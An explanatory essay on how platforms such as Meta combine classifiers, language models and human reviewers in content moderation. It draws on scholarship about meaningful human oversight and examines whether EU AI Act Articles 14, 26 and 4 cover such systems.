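# Human Oversight of Automated Content Moderation: Assessing Flags, Using AI-Generated Reasons, and the Authority to Overrule Them

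## How platforms divide moderation between software and people

Content moderation means applying a platform's rules to what people post on it. The rules forbid things like threats, fraud and sexual solicitation, and a platform enforces them by removing posts, limiting how far they spread, labelling them or disabling accounts. On the largest services, software makes most of these decisions because there is too much content for people to review it all. Users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). People decide far fewer cases. Those who rule on flagged posts or users' appeals are called reviewers, and many work for outside contractors such as Accenture. "Human oversight" is a wider term that covers monitoring an automated system and being able to correct, override or stop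 it, whether or not anyone looks at a particular post.

Moderation can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful removal is action against content that breaks no rule, and a missed violation is rule-breaking content that stays up. Meta estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content users produce on its two services. That could still mean up to a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion posts. The percentage also doesn't show how often a removal is a mistake, because it is a share of all content, most of which nobody would think of removing.

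### The route of one post

When a user uploads a video, the check that takes the least computing usually comes first. Software computes a "hash" of the file, a short string of characters derived from its contents, and compares it with hashes of files that people have already judged to break a rule, such as known images of child abuse. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but a "perceptual" hash changes little when someone crops or compresses the picture, so it also catches near-copies. A match requires no fresh judgement because the platform applies its earlier decision to every copy. This suits child abuse images, but it also repeats mistaken decisions and ignores context, such as a journalist posting extremist footage in order to report on it.

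Most uploads match nothing and go on to the classifiers. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely content is to break a given rule, typically between 0 and 1. A platform runs many of them, such as one for threats and another for nudity. It sets thresholds, the scores at which it removes content, limits it or sends it to review. In an invented example, a platform might remove a post automatically at 0.95 or above, queue it for a reviewer between 0.70 and 0.95, and otherwise leave it alone. If the platform lowers the upper threshold to 0.90, its software will remove more real threats without review, but also more jokes and quotations. If the platform raises the threshold, the queue grows and some violations stay up longer. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding, for millions of posts at once, how many wrongful removals the platform will accept for each violation it catches.

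A score above a threshold produces a flag, a signal that a post or account may break a rule. Users also produce flags when they report something, and the two kinds can conflict. A Facebook post two weeks before the October 2024 elections in Iraqi Kurdistan included an audio clip that drew more than 200,000 views. The National (2025) reported that some viewers flagged the clip as manipulated, but Meta decided not to label it as AI-generated, citing an internal "classifier score".

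Platforms have recently begun to add another check, by a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that runs chatbots. The LLM receives the post and the text of the rule, and returns a verdict, often with a written explanation called a rationale. Platforms can use this check before human review, to shorten the reviewers' queue, or instead of human review.

After that the software acts on the post, leaves it up or puts it in the queue for review. Meta says, in an account last updated in November 2024, that most cases are simple and that people get the ones where the sentiment is unclear, the language is complex or the image depends on context. It orders the queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. An obscure post about a minor matter can therefore wait a long time. A user's report does not guarantee that a person will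 read the post, since Meta lets its software decide on reports that it can analyse. Reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, but Meta ended this because so many of the reported posts were trivial or plainly within the rules.

The reviewer then decides. A decision that replaces one the software has already made is called an override. A reviewer who lacks the expertise or authority for a case can escalate it to someone who has them. If the platform removes or restricts the post, it notifies the user. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how platforms moderate content, generally requires the platform to give reasons. The user can appeal, and a person may review the appeal even if software alone made the first decision.

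Users do not see the last stage, in which Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. Each decision therefore settles a case and also becomes an example for training the next version of the software. If a reviewer accepts flags without checking them, the software's mistakes stand, and it is then trained on them as decisions confirmed by a person.

### Classifiers and language models

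A classifier learns a rule from posts that reviewers have labelled as violating or harmless. It gives each post a score, which is a number with no explanation attached, and training adjusts the model until the scores separate the two groups as well as they can. Training uses only the labels, not the written policy, so if the platform changes its policy, for instance to permit threatening words in news reports, the classifier keeps scoring posts under the old one until engineers gather new labels and retrain it.

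An LLM has already learned a great deal about language from general text, and the platform gives it the rule in words with each post. The policy team can change the rule by editing that text. Within limits, an LLM can also use context that changes a post's meaning, such as a caption that condemns what the video shows. An LLM needs more computing per post than simpler classifiers do, which is a reason to run those classifiers on every post and use the LLM only for posts with middling scores. Reviewers should not assume that an LLM's rationale shows how it actually reached its verdict.

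The contrast is less clear in practice. A company can also train an LLM on past rulings. Meta's LLMs learned in part from reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Companies also run both kinds of model together. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Meta employees who spoke to the *Guardian* in November 2026 described a mixture of LLMs and older filtering and classifying algorithms. One of them said that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems rank and classify posts, which makes it extremely hard for staff to work out the reasons for some decisions. A decision that reaches a reviewer with a fluent rationale may therefore already have passed through several other models.

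How much better LLMs handle difficult content is in dispute. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, older classifiers struggle with satire and changing language, and LLMs are supposed to do better at both. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, are more cautious. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that, in their experience, AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also expect real benefits if the new systems perform as Meta hopes, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected.

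### In the loop, on the loop, in command

People can oversee this software in several ways. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, named three arrangements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and much of the later debate uses its terms.

With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group noted that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. In moderation, the software flags a post, and the post stays as it is until a reviewer decides what to do with it.

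With a human on the loop, people can intervene when designing the system and monitor it while it runs. They choose thresholds, test new models and check samples of finished decisions, but the software handles each post on its own. Some faults are visible only to people monitoring the system as a whole. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled wrongful removals for what the company calls a very brief period. A reviewer working through a queue would have seen a few odd cases, but someone watching the totals could have noticed the jump.

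A human in command can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it. A manager exercises this authority by ruling that software may not disable a news outlet's account without a person's approval, or by switching off automatic removal for a language in which the classifier performs badly.

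A large platform normally uses all three arrangements at once, for different kinds of content. Appeals against automatic removals do not fit neatly into any of them, because the reviewer takes part in an individual decision only after it has taken effect. The post has been down in the meantime, perhaps for the few days in which it mattered. The term "human in the loop" also has different meanings. When Aswad and colleagues call for "human-in-the-loop" retraining, they mean that people should correct the models after audits, which is valuable but does not help a user whose post has just been removed. A company's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop means little unless the company says which decisions the person takes part in, and whether this happens before or after they take effect.

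### Forty-five flags on one speech

One video from Pakistan went through most of these stages. On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a Facebook video of a politician from Balochistan addressing the national parliament. He described an ancient Egyptian "tradition" of sacrificing people to control the Nile's floods. Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) quotes him as saying that things in Pakistan would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He included himself and his colleagues among those who should go. The outlet's caption repeated the line about hanging and mentioned the stir it had caused in the chamber. Users shared the post about 20,000 times.

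According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems flagged the video as a possible violation 45 times between June and September 2023, and each flag created a report for review. Reviewers who work through the general queue looked at two of these reports. One found no violation, while the other found that the video broke the rule against violence and incitement. The video stayed up while the case was pending because the outlet was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts from certain accounts an additional level of review. Meta then escalated the video to its policy and subject experts, who found no violation.

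The experts had several reasons for leaving the video up. A news outlet had posted the speech to inform people, and Meta's rules allow threatening language in posts that raise awareness. The video ran for ten minutes, which put the line about hanging in context, and the caption did not endorse the speaker. Meta also argued that the statement was political exaggeration rather than a credible threat, because it drew a comparison with an ancient myth and was aimed at unnamed generals and judges. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, and on 4 April 2024 the Board upheld the decision to leave the video up. The Board had consulted experts on Pakistani politics, who said that politicians there commonly use provocative language to draw attention to an issue.

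A call to hang two hundred people looks like a threat, so a classifier trained on threats should give it a high score. But because all 45 flags came from one company's systems and the video had not changed, they were little more evidence than a single flag, and a reviewer would have been wrong to rely on the count. The decision depended on knowledge from outside the sentence, about who had posted it, how Pakistani politicians talk, and an exception to the rule.

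That exception was hard to find because in May 2023 the allowance for raising awareness appeared only in Meta's internal guidance to reviewers. Meta added it to the public rules on 6 December 2023. Before then, an LLM working from the public text alone would have had no basis for allowing a threat in a news report. The Board also conceded that telling figurative threats from credible ones is difficult "at-scale", meaning in the ordinary queue, as two reviewers of the same ten minutes had just shown. Sending a case to a person therefore does not guarantee the right answer. Here it came from the third level of human review, which the post reached because of whose account it was on.

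### Meta's move to LLMs in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps to enforce its rules, and would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the same day that the new tools use large language models, though Meta (2026) did not use the term LLM. Meta says the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier technology covered about 80 languages. It also says software is better suited than people to some work, such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas like drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

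Meta said it would move a policy area to what it calls "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had consistently beaten the existing systems in all of the company's tests (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta Transparency Center, 19 March 2026). The tests compare an AI system's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers, and monitoring continues after deployment. Meta runs the tests and judges the results itself, and it says they show the new systems making fewer mistakes than people.

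The change then happened faster than "the next few years" had suggested. In June 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company planned to raise the figure above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Outlets relaying the report disagreed about when LLMs had replaced the first half. The Decoder put it in 2025, while the Chinese 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) and the Swedish Omni's *Meta hårdsatsar på att låta AI sköta moderering* put it in 2026, and heise online gave no year. The later date is much more likely, because on 19 March 2026 Meta still described itself as experimenting with the new systems and, in its integrity reports of the same day, as only beginning to deploy them.

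"Half" here means half of the requests for human review, the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, and not half of all moderation, most of which software was already doing. LLMs now handle some of the cases that older systems left to people because they were difficult, so the change matters more for human oversight than an equal gain in spam detection would.

In the expert group's terms, Meta is moving people from in the loop to on the loop. Its specialists will write the policies, train and evaluate the models and monitor their performance, while fewer people rule on individual posts. Some employees think this has gone too far too fast. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relates what they told the *Guardian* in November. They said that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that break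 no rule, and that users find it harder than before to get such mistakes corrected. These are the impressions of unnamed insiders, and Meta disputes them. Still, they describe the problems one would expect when a company moves reviewers off individual posts before any outsider has checked the systems replacing them.

Meta has publicly reserved few decisions for people. It says they will make "the most complex, high‑impact decisions" and gives two examples: making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and informing law enforcement when the law requires it. Removing a single post is much more common. Meta promises that users can still appeal such a removal, but not that a person will decide the appeal. Until now, reviewers have usually done so, according to 凤凰网科技.

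## Deciding what the human reviewer is for

Suppose software has removed a news outlet's video and the outlet's appeal reaches a reviewer. If the platform wants her to catch mistakes, she has to see the whole video, know the exceptions to the rule and be able to restore the post. If the platform wants her to explain the removal to the outlet, she has to know what led the software to remove the video, but she doesn't need the power to restore it. If the platform only wants someone to blame if the removal becomes a scandal, her name just has to be on the decision. No single screen, quota or training course suits all three jobs, so a platform has to decide which job the reviewer will do before it designs them.

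In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers often require a person to take part in automated decisions, in fields from medicine to warfare, but rarely say what the person should achieve. Nobody can then tell whether the person has helped.

"Humans in the Loop" calls the usual mistake in adding a human reviewer the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Someone notices that software handles context badly and people handle it well, adds a person, and expects the strengths of both. But the software also changes the person's work. A reviewer who used to judge posts may now spend the day confirming correct flags while watching for the rare wrong one, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

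### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person might be put in the loop to fill. One reviewer can fill several at once, and some of the roles don't improve accuracy. Most of the paper's examples come from other fields, but every role has a counterpart in moderation.

In the familiar corrective role, the reviewer improves the software's results. Sometimes the software is simply wrong, as when a classifier takes a photograph of sand dunes for nudity. A reviewer can fix that in seconds if she can see the picture and reverse the decision. Sometimes a rule that works in general gives the wrong answer in a particular case, as with the Pakistani politician who talked of hanging 200 people. To correct this, the reviewer needs local knowledge, the full list of exceptions and the time to use them. The software may also be biased, for instance if it flags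 harmless posts in one dialect far more often than in another. A reviewer who sees one post at a time will probably never notice this, so she needs figures broken down by language and access to someone who can change the threshold or the training data.

A case from Michigan gives some idea of how much correction to expect from human reviewers. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. The software sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and when no answer came it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is still terrible. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the reviewers.

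In a resilience role, the reviewer steps in when the system fails. If someone mistakenly adds an innocent news photograph to a database of banned images, the software will start deleting every copy, and a reviewer on call has to notice and stop it. That reviewer needs an alarm, the authority to switch off automatic removal, and practice. Practice is hard to provide because, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), people stay competent to oversee an AI system by doing the work that the system now does. A platform that automates nearly all its routine decisions would have to keep giving these reviewers ordinary cases to decide.

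A person can also be useful for being slow, which Crootof and colleagues call a friction role. For example, a coordinated campaign of user reports could lead the software to disable hundreds of activists' accounts within an hour. If the software has to wait for a person's approval, staff have time to discover the campaign, even if the person usually approves what the software proposes. The delay also keeps accounts making real threats active for longer.

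A reviewer in a justificatory role gives reasons for decisions. She might tell a user which sentence of a post broke which rule, and answer the user's reply. She needs to understand how the system reached its decision, or she will be making up a plausible story afterwards. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data affected their views far more. A human explainer could therefore make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the explanation is true, which is a temptation for companies.

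The interface role is more modest. A support agent might help someone with a disabled account find the right appeal form, and restate an angry, confused message using the categories the software accepts. The agent needs to know the user's language and have access to the case file, but doesn't have to judge anything.

The dignitary role exists for the person affected by the decision. Someone who has lost an account with ten years of photographs and contacts tells her side to another person, who needs time to read it. A person in an accountability role answers for the outcome, like a senior manager who signs the order to suspend a head of state's account. Crootof and colleagues argue that this is fair if the manager has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. If not, the manager is what Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who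 takes the blame without having had any control.

Two roles require only that the person be present. In a stand-in role, the reviewer lets the company show that it has done something about the risks of automation. The company can tell a regulator that people review its removals, and nobody asks how they review them. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now serve this role. In a "warm body" role, the reviewer is there to preserve a job, for example because a union has negotiated a minimum number of moderators. Professionals often present this aim as a concern about errors, which obscures another possible remedy, demanding better software.

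In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), legal scholars Griffin and Stallman call job preservation a very bad reason for human review, since the jobs are stressful, badly paid and closely monitored. They also doubt that accountability is a good reason, because the DSA already governs the platforms' own liability. They see the most value in people who correct the system and in people who justify and explain its decisions to users.

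A platform should write down whichever roles it chooses for its human reviewers. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers either to state the human's role or to require designers to state it, though they expect that few designers will admit to wanting a human there to absorb liability.

### Three arguments against relying on reviewers

A clear role is of little use if people cannot perform it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world, ranging from restrictions on decisions made solely by software to demands for "meaningful human review". The documents rarely include evidence that oversight works, and most of their references to research warn that people rely too much on algorithmic advice. In Green's own reading, the vast majority of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do any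 of the things these policies expect of them. A large part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Green also objects that the promise of a human check makes bad tools acceptable. If a classifier for terrorist propaganda keeps mistaking Arabic news reports for recruitment videos, a platform might hesitate to let it remove posts on its own. Once the platform promises that a reviewer will confirm each removal, the classifier seems safe to use. But if the reviewers then accept nearly everything it flags, the promise has only made it easier to adopt a faulty tool.

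Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the justification for public review and approval. He does not conclude that they should drop human reviewers and let the software decide alone. He thinks they should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a person checking it. Green wrote about governments, though he thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A platform could easily adopt his demand for evidence by testing reviewers on posts whose correct outcome it already knows. Public approval is harder to apply to platforms, because the public does not vote on a private company's classifiers.

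The Michigan figures are at least consistent with reviewers catching many errors, so we shouldn't take Green's argument too far. But he doesn't need to show that human review never helps, because a legislator who permits a risky tool on the grounds that a person will check it is relying on that person to catch most of the errors, not just some.

When the check fails, the reviewer may also take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. Airline pilots can end up in this position. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of the flight, but the pilots are legally responsible throughout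 (Slate, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, 2016).

Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the American destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain was using it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let the helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers.

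In moderation, the captain's equivalent might be a contractor's employee who confirms hundreds of flags a day, including one on a video that documents a war crime. When the removal becomes news, the company apologises for "human error" and sends her for retraining. That is unfair to her and does not fix the cause, because nobody has examined the threshold that produced the flag or the quota that left her no time to watch the video.

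Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies platforms, criticises the focus on individual posts, and her criticism would apply even if reviewers were excellent. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, described a move away from "posts-as-trumps", in which a user's right to post overrides other interests, towards balancing interests across the whole system. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argued against the common picture of moderation as a sort of court, where a hierarchy of moderators applies rules to one post after another. Regulators who hold this picture try to make platforms accountable by giving users more rights of appeal. She calls the result "accountability theatre", because the most important decisions, including the design of the rules and of the software that applies them, are made before any individual case arises.

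Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts a month and 5% of the removals are wrong. If users appeal a tenth of those 50,000 wrongful removals and reviewers get every appeal right, 5,000 posts return and 45,000 stay down. If engineers instead retrain the classifier and halve its error rate, they prevent 25,000 wrongful removals a month. That is five times as many as the reviewers reverse, and it includes many that users would never have appealed.

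### What the individual user is owed

The engineers' 25,000 do little to help a reporter whose video is among the other 25,000. Each speaker has a right to freedom of expression, so a company can't make up for silencing one person by silencing fewer people overall.

The philosopher Dietrich (2024), in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, holds that the largest networks are public enough for users to have a right of free expression on them, including a right to hear what others say. He also thinks the only feasible human supervision is monitoring the software's overall activity after the fact, and he concedes that this cannot fully protect an individual's right. He still defends relying on it, because hate speech frightens its targets into silence and so limits free expression too. This is a reason to accept some wrongful removals, but it doesn't show that the people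 who suffer them are owed nothing.

Human-rights bodies have tended to insist on a remedy for each person. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression and the Council of Europe have both called for moderation decisions to be open to human review. The rapporteur's reasons include software's trouble with context and with differences of language and culture, and the need to remedy the harm automated systems do. The digital-rights group EFF likewise wants automation to help people rather than replace them. It would let companies remove content automatically only if they are sufficiently confident that the process is accurate. To know whether it is accurate enough, companies would have to measure the whole system, much as Douek wants.

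The argument from dignity concerns how a person learns of a decision and whether anyone has listened to them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, argues that courts and public agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what a prison term or the loss of benefits would mean. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this argument, in which a decision is more humane simply because a human made it, from a weaker one, in which the human decision-maker matters because she can consider the circumstances or let the user object.

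Griffin and Stallman doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to have a poorly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post. This is a good objection to the strong version of the dignity argument but a much less effective one to the weaker version, since a glance gives the user no chance to explain anything. The dignity argument supports fewer reviews with more time for each, and it matters more when someone loses an account than when a platform removes a joke. Griffin and Stallman think that people who lose all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human.

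Decisions on single cases can also improve the system. Meta's Oversight Board rules on individual posts, and Douek criticizes it in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) but credits it with meaningful reforms to Meta's moderation systems. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), the legal scholar Kate Klonick responds to Douek's 2022 article, objecting that calling some things "systemic" and others not does not amount to systems thinking. An appeal is part of the system too, and it can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure. But the Board is independent of Meta and publishes its reasoning, while a reviewer in the ordinary queue may spot the same fault and have nobody to report it to.

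Douek is right about where most errors come from, and a platform that wants fewer of them should assign its best people to thresholds, training data and samples of decisions. It also owes anyone it has wronged a hearing by a person who can put the matter right. A long queue of hurried confirmations neither reduces errors nor provides such a hearing, and it is the arrangement that defenders of individual judgement have most reason to reject.

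### Four conditions, and some distrust

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), a reviewer would need to meet four conditions to be effective.

Causal power is the ability to influence the system in relevant ways. A reviewer has it if her decision restores a post rather than going into a file that nobody reads. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains this as knowledge of the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. For a reviewer, this includes the post and its context, the rule and its exceptions, and what will happen when she presses a button. Self-control means that she can act on her own judgement and stay attentive, which exhaustion can prevent. Fitting intentions are aims that suit the role. A well-informed reviewer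 who could correct a mistake but won't make the effort is not an effective overseer.

Sterz and colleagues add that how much power and knowledge a person needs depends on the context. Someone who decides appeals needs to be able to restore posts, but someone who labels old posts to train a classifier doesn't.

Power and knowledge are also what people usually require before they hold someone morally responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The experiment recorded how the overseers themselves felt, and an employer or a newspaper might still blame them. But it suggests that a platform can't expect reviewers to feel responsible when their choices make no difference.

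A platform that meets all four conditions could later stop meeting some of them, as people tire and managers change the targets. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers will sometimes fail because they lack competence or have harmful incentives. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens can reasonably trust a democratic government partly because its institutions are built on distrust, with elections and courts to restrain whoever holds power. He wants to treat the overseers of AI the same way. His six principles include justification, which requires overseers to give reasons for their decisions, and periodical mandates, which limit how long they hold the role. A platform could apply this approach by asking for a short written reason in difficult cases, rotating the people who supervise a queue, and having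 a second reviewer decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first decision.

### Thirty seconds and no override button

Suppose an employer expects a reviewer to make a decision every 30 seconds. At this pace she handles 120 posts an hour, or 960 in an eight-hour shift without a break. Her screen shows a post that the software has already removed, the rule it supposedly broke, and one button, marked "confirm". She can type a comment but cannot restore the post.

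She fails the condition of causal power. Even if she recognises every mistake, every post stays down unless somebody reads the comments and acts on them. Sterz and colleagues require all four conditions, so meeting the other three would not make up for this.

Her epistemic access varies with the post. Thirty seconds is enough for the sand dunes. In the same time she can watch only a twentieth of the ten-minute speech from the Pakistani parliament, and she has no time left to find out who posted it or whether the rules make an exception for news. Her self-control suffers because the quota sets her pace and she has to keep it up all day. She may begin with good intentions, but if her pay depends on speed and her comments never change anything, she has little reason to keep looking for mistakes.

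To fill the corrective role, the reviewer needs both an override button and an end to the quota. If the platform adds the button but keeps the quota, she can correct obvious errors, but she won't have time to watch the whole parliamentary speech and will get it right only by luck. If the platform drops the quota but adds no button, she can watch the whole speech and conclude that it breaks no rule, but she will still have to confirm the removal.

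She cannot do much for the user's dignity either, since she has no time to read what the user has to say. She could explain removals to users if she had more time and better information. The only roles she already fills completely are stand-in and liability sponge. The company can truthfully announce that a person reviews every removal. It can even announce that its reviewers agree with the software in 100% of cases, but only because their screen has no button for disagreeing.

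Laux's distrust would reveal some of this. Suppose a second reviewer, with plenty of time and no knowledge of the earlier decisions, checks 100 of the confirmed removals and finds 12 wrong. If those errors count against the first reviewer in an appraisal, the company has merely built a more thorough moral crumple zone. The errors should be reported to whoever set the quota and left out the button, and someone should be checking that person's decisions too.

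## What the EU AI Act means by human oversight, and whether it covers moderation

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal standard for human oversight, but it applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation. The employer of the reviewer whose only button is marked "confirm" would therefore not be breaking Article 14, although this arrangement would not meet its standard. A few tools that platforms use alongside moderation may be on the list, and one weaker duty, on staff training, applies to every AI system.

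The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions of both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If a small forum buys a threat classifier from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the forum is the deployer. A company like Meta, which builds models for its own use, is both. When a platform hires a contractor to review posts with the platform's software, the platform most likely remains the deployer, even though the contractor chooses the staff and sets their hours.

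### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider could not omit an override button and leave its customers to solve the problem. But the paragraph does not require a person to approve each decision. Software that removes posts on its own could meet the requirement if the people monitoring it can see what it is doing and step in. The Commission's 2019 expert group called this kind of oversight "human-on-the-loop".

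Under the second paragraph, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Moderation can create these risks by wrongly removing content, which restricts someone's freedom of expression, or by missing a threat, which can endanger someone's life. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a campaign of false user reports meant to get an activist's account disabled.

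The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider builds some measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. It must identify both kinds before it sells the system. For a threat classifier, the provider might build an alarm that goes off when removals in one language suddenly double, and tell the deployer to have someone on call who reads that language.

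The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, which for a reviewer might mean knowing that a classifier has seen very little Urdu;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make;
- interpret the output correctly, including what a score of 0.92 does and doesn't tell them;
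- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Providers must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so one person need not have all of them. A reviewer needs to be able to restore a post, while an on-call engineer can have the power to stop the classifier.

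The list touches on three of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, power and, through the clause on automation bias, self-control. It leaves out the fourth, fitting intentions, so a reviewer could have all five abilities and still not use them.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 is much stricter but applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where the requirement is considered disproportionate. Article 14 does not require human confirmation before action in any other case.

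### What deployers owe their overseers and staff

Article 14 is addressed to providers, and the matching duty for deployers is in Article 26(2). According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A reviewer who can't read the language of a post lacks competence, and one who can't restore the post lacks authority. The provision doesn't mention time, but a reviewer given thirty seconds to assess a ten-minute video probably lacks the necessary support.

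The next paragraph of Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Two deployers of the same system could therefore give their overseers very different workloads and both claim to comply. Article 26 is more definite about other duties. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act.

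The academic article *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the Commission's original proposal for paying little attention to overseers' responsibilities. The criticism is still fair, because although the final Act lists what overseers must have and be able to do, an overseer who meets all of these requirements could accept every flag without breaking any rule addressed to her.

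Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, so it binds a platform that moderates with AI. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small firms in particular.

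The duty extends to other people who operate AI systems on a company's behalf, so it covers a contractor's employees who review a platform's flags. The platform must also consider the reviewers' experience and the people on whom it uses the system. A general video about chatbots would be poor preparation for someone who judges threats in Balochi. Still, a platform could probably satisfy the new Article 4 by offering its reviewers a sensible course, even if half of them were confused afterwards.

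### Why moderation is not on the list

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first, which does not apply to a moderation classifier, is to be a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts. The second is to have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which cover eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

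The "democratic processes" entry covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote, not the removal of political posts in general. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A provider that sells a classifier for detecting threats therefore does not intend it to influence an election, even if a badly set threshold leads to the removal of posts by one party's supporters in the last week of the campaign.

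Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without new legislation. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, shows no change to that article. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing fields and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission would have to argue that moderation in general belongs to the administration of justice or to democratic processes, and platforms would probably contest this in court. The Commission must also consider how far existing EU law already reduces the risk and offers redress, and the DSA does some of both for moderation. If legislators want Article 14 to cover moderation, amending the Act is the safer route.

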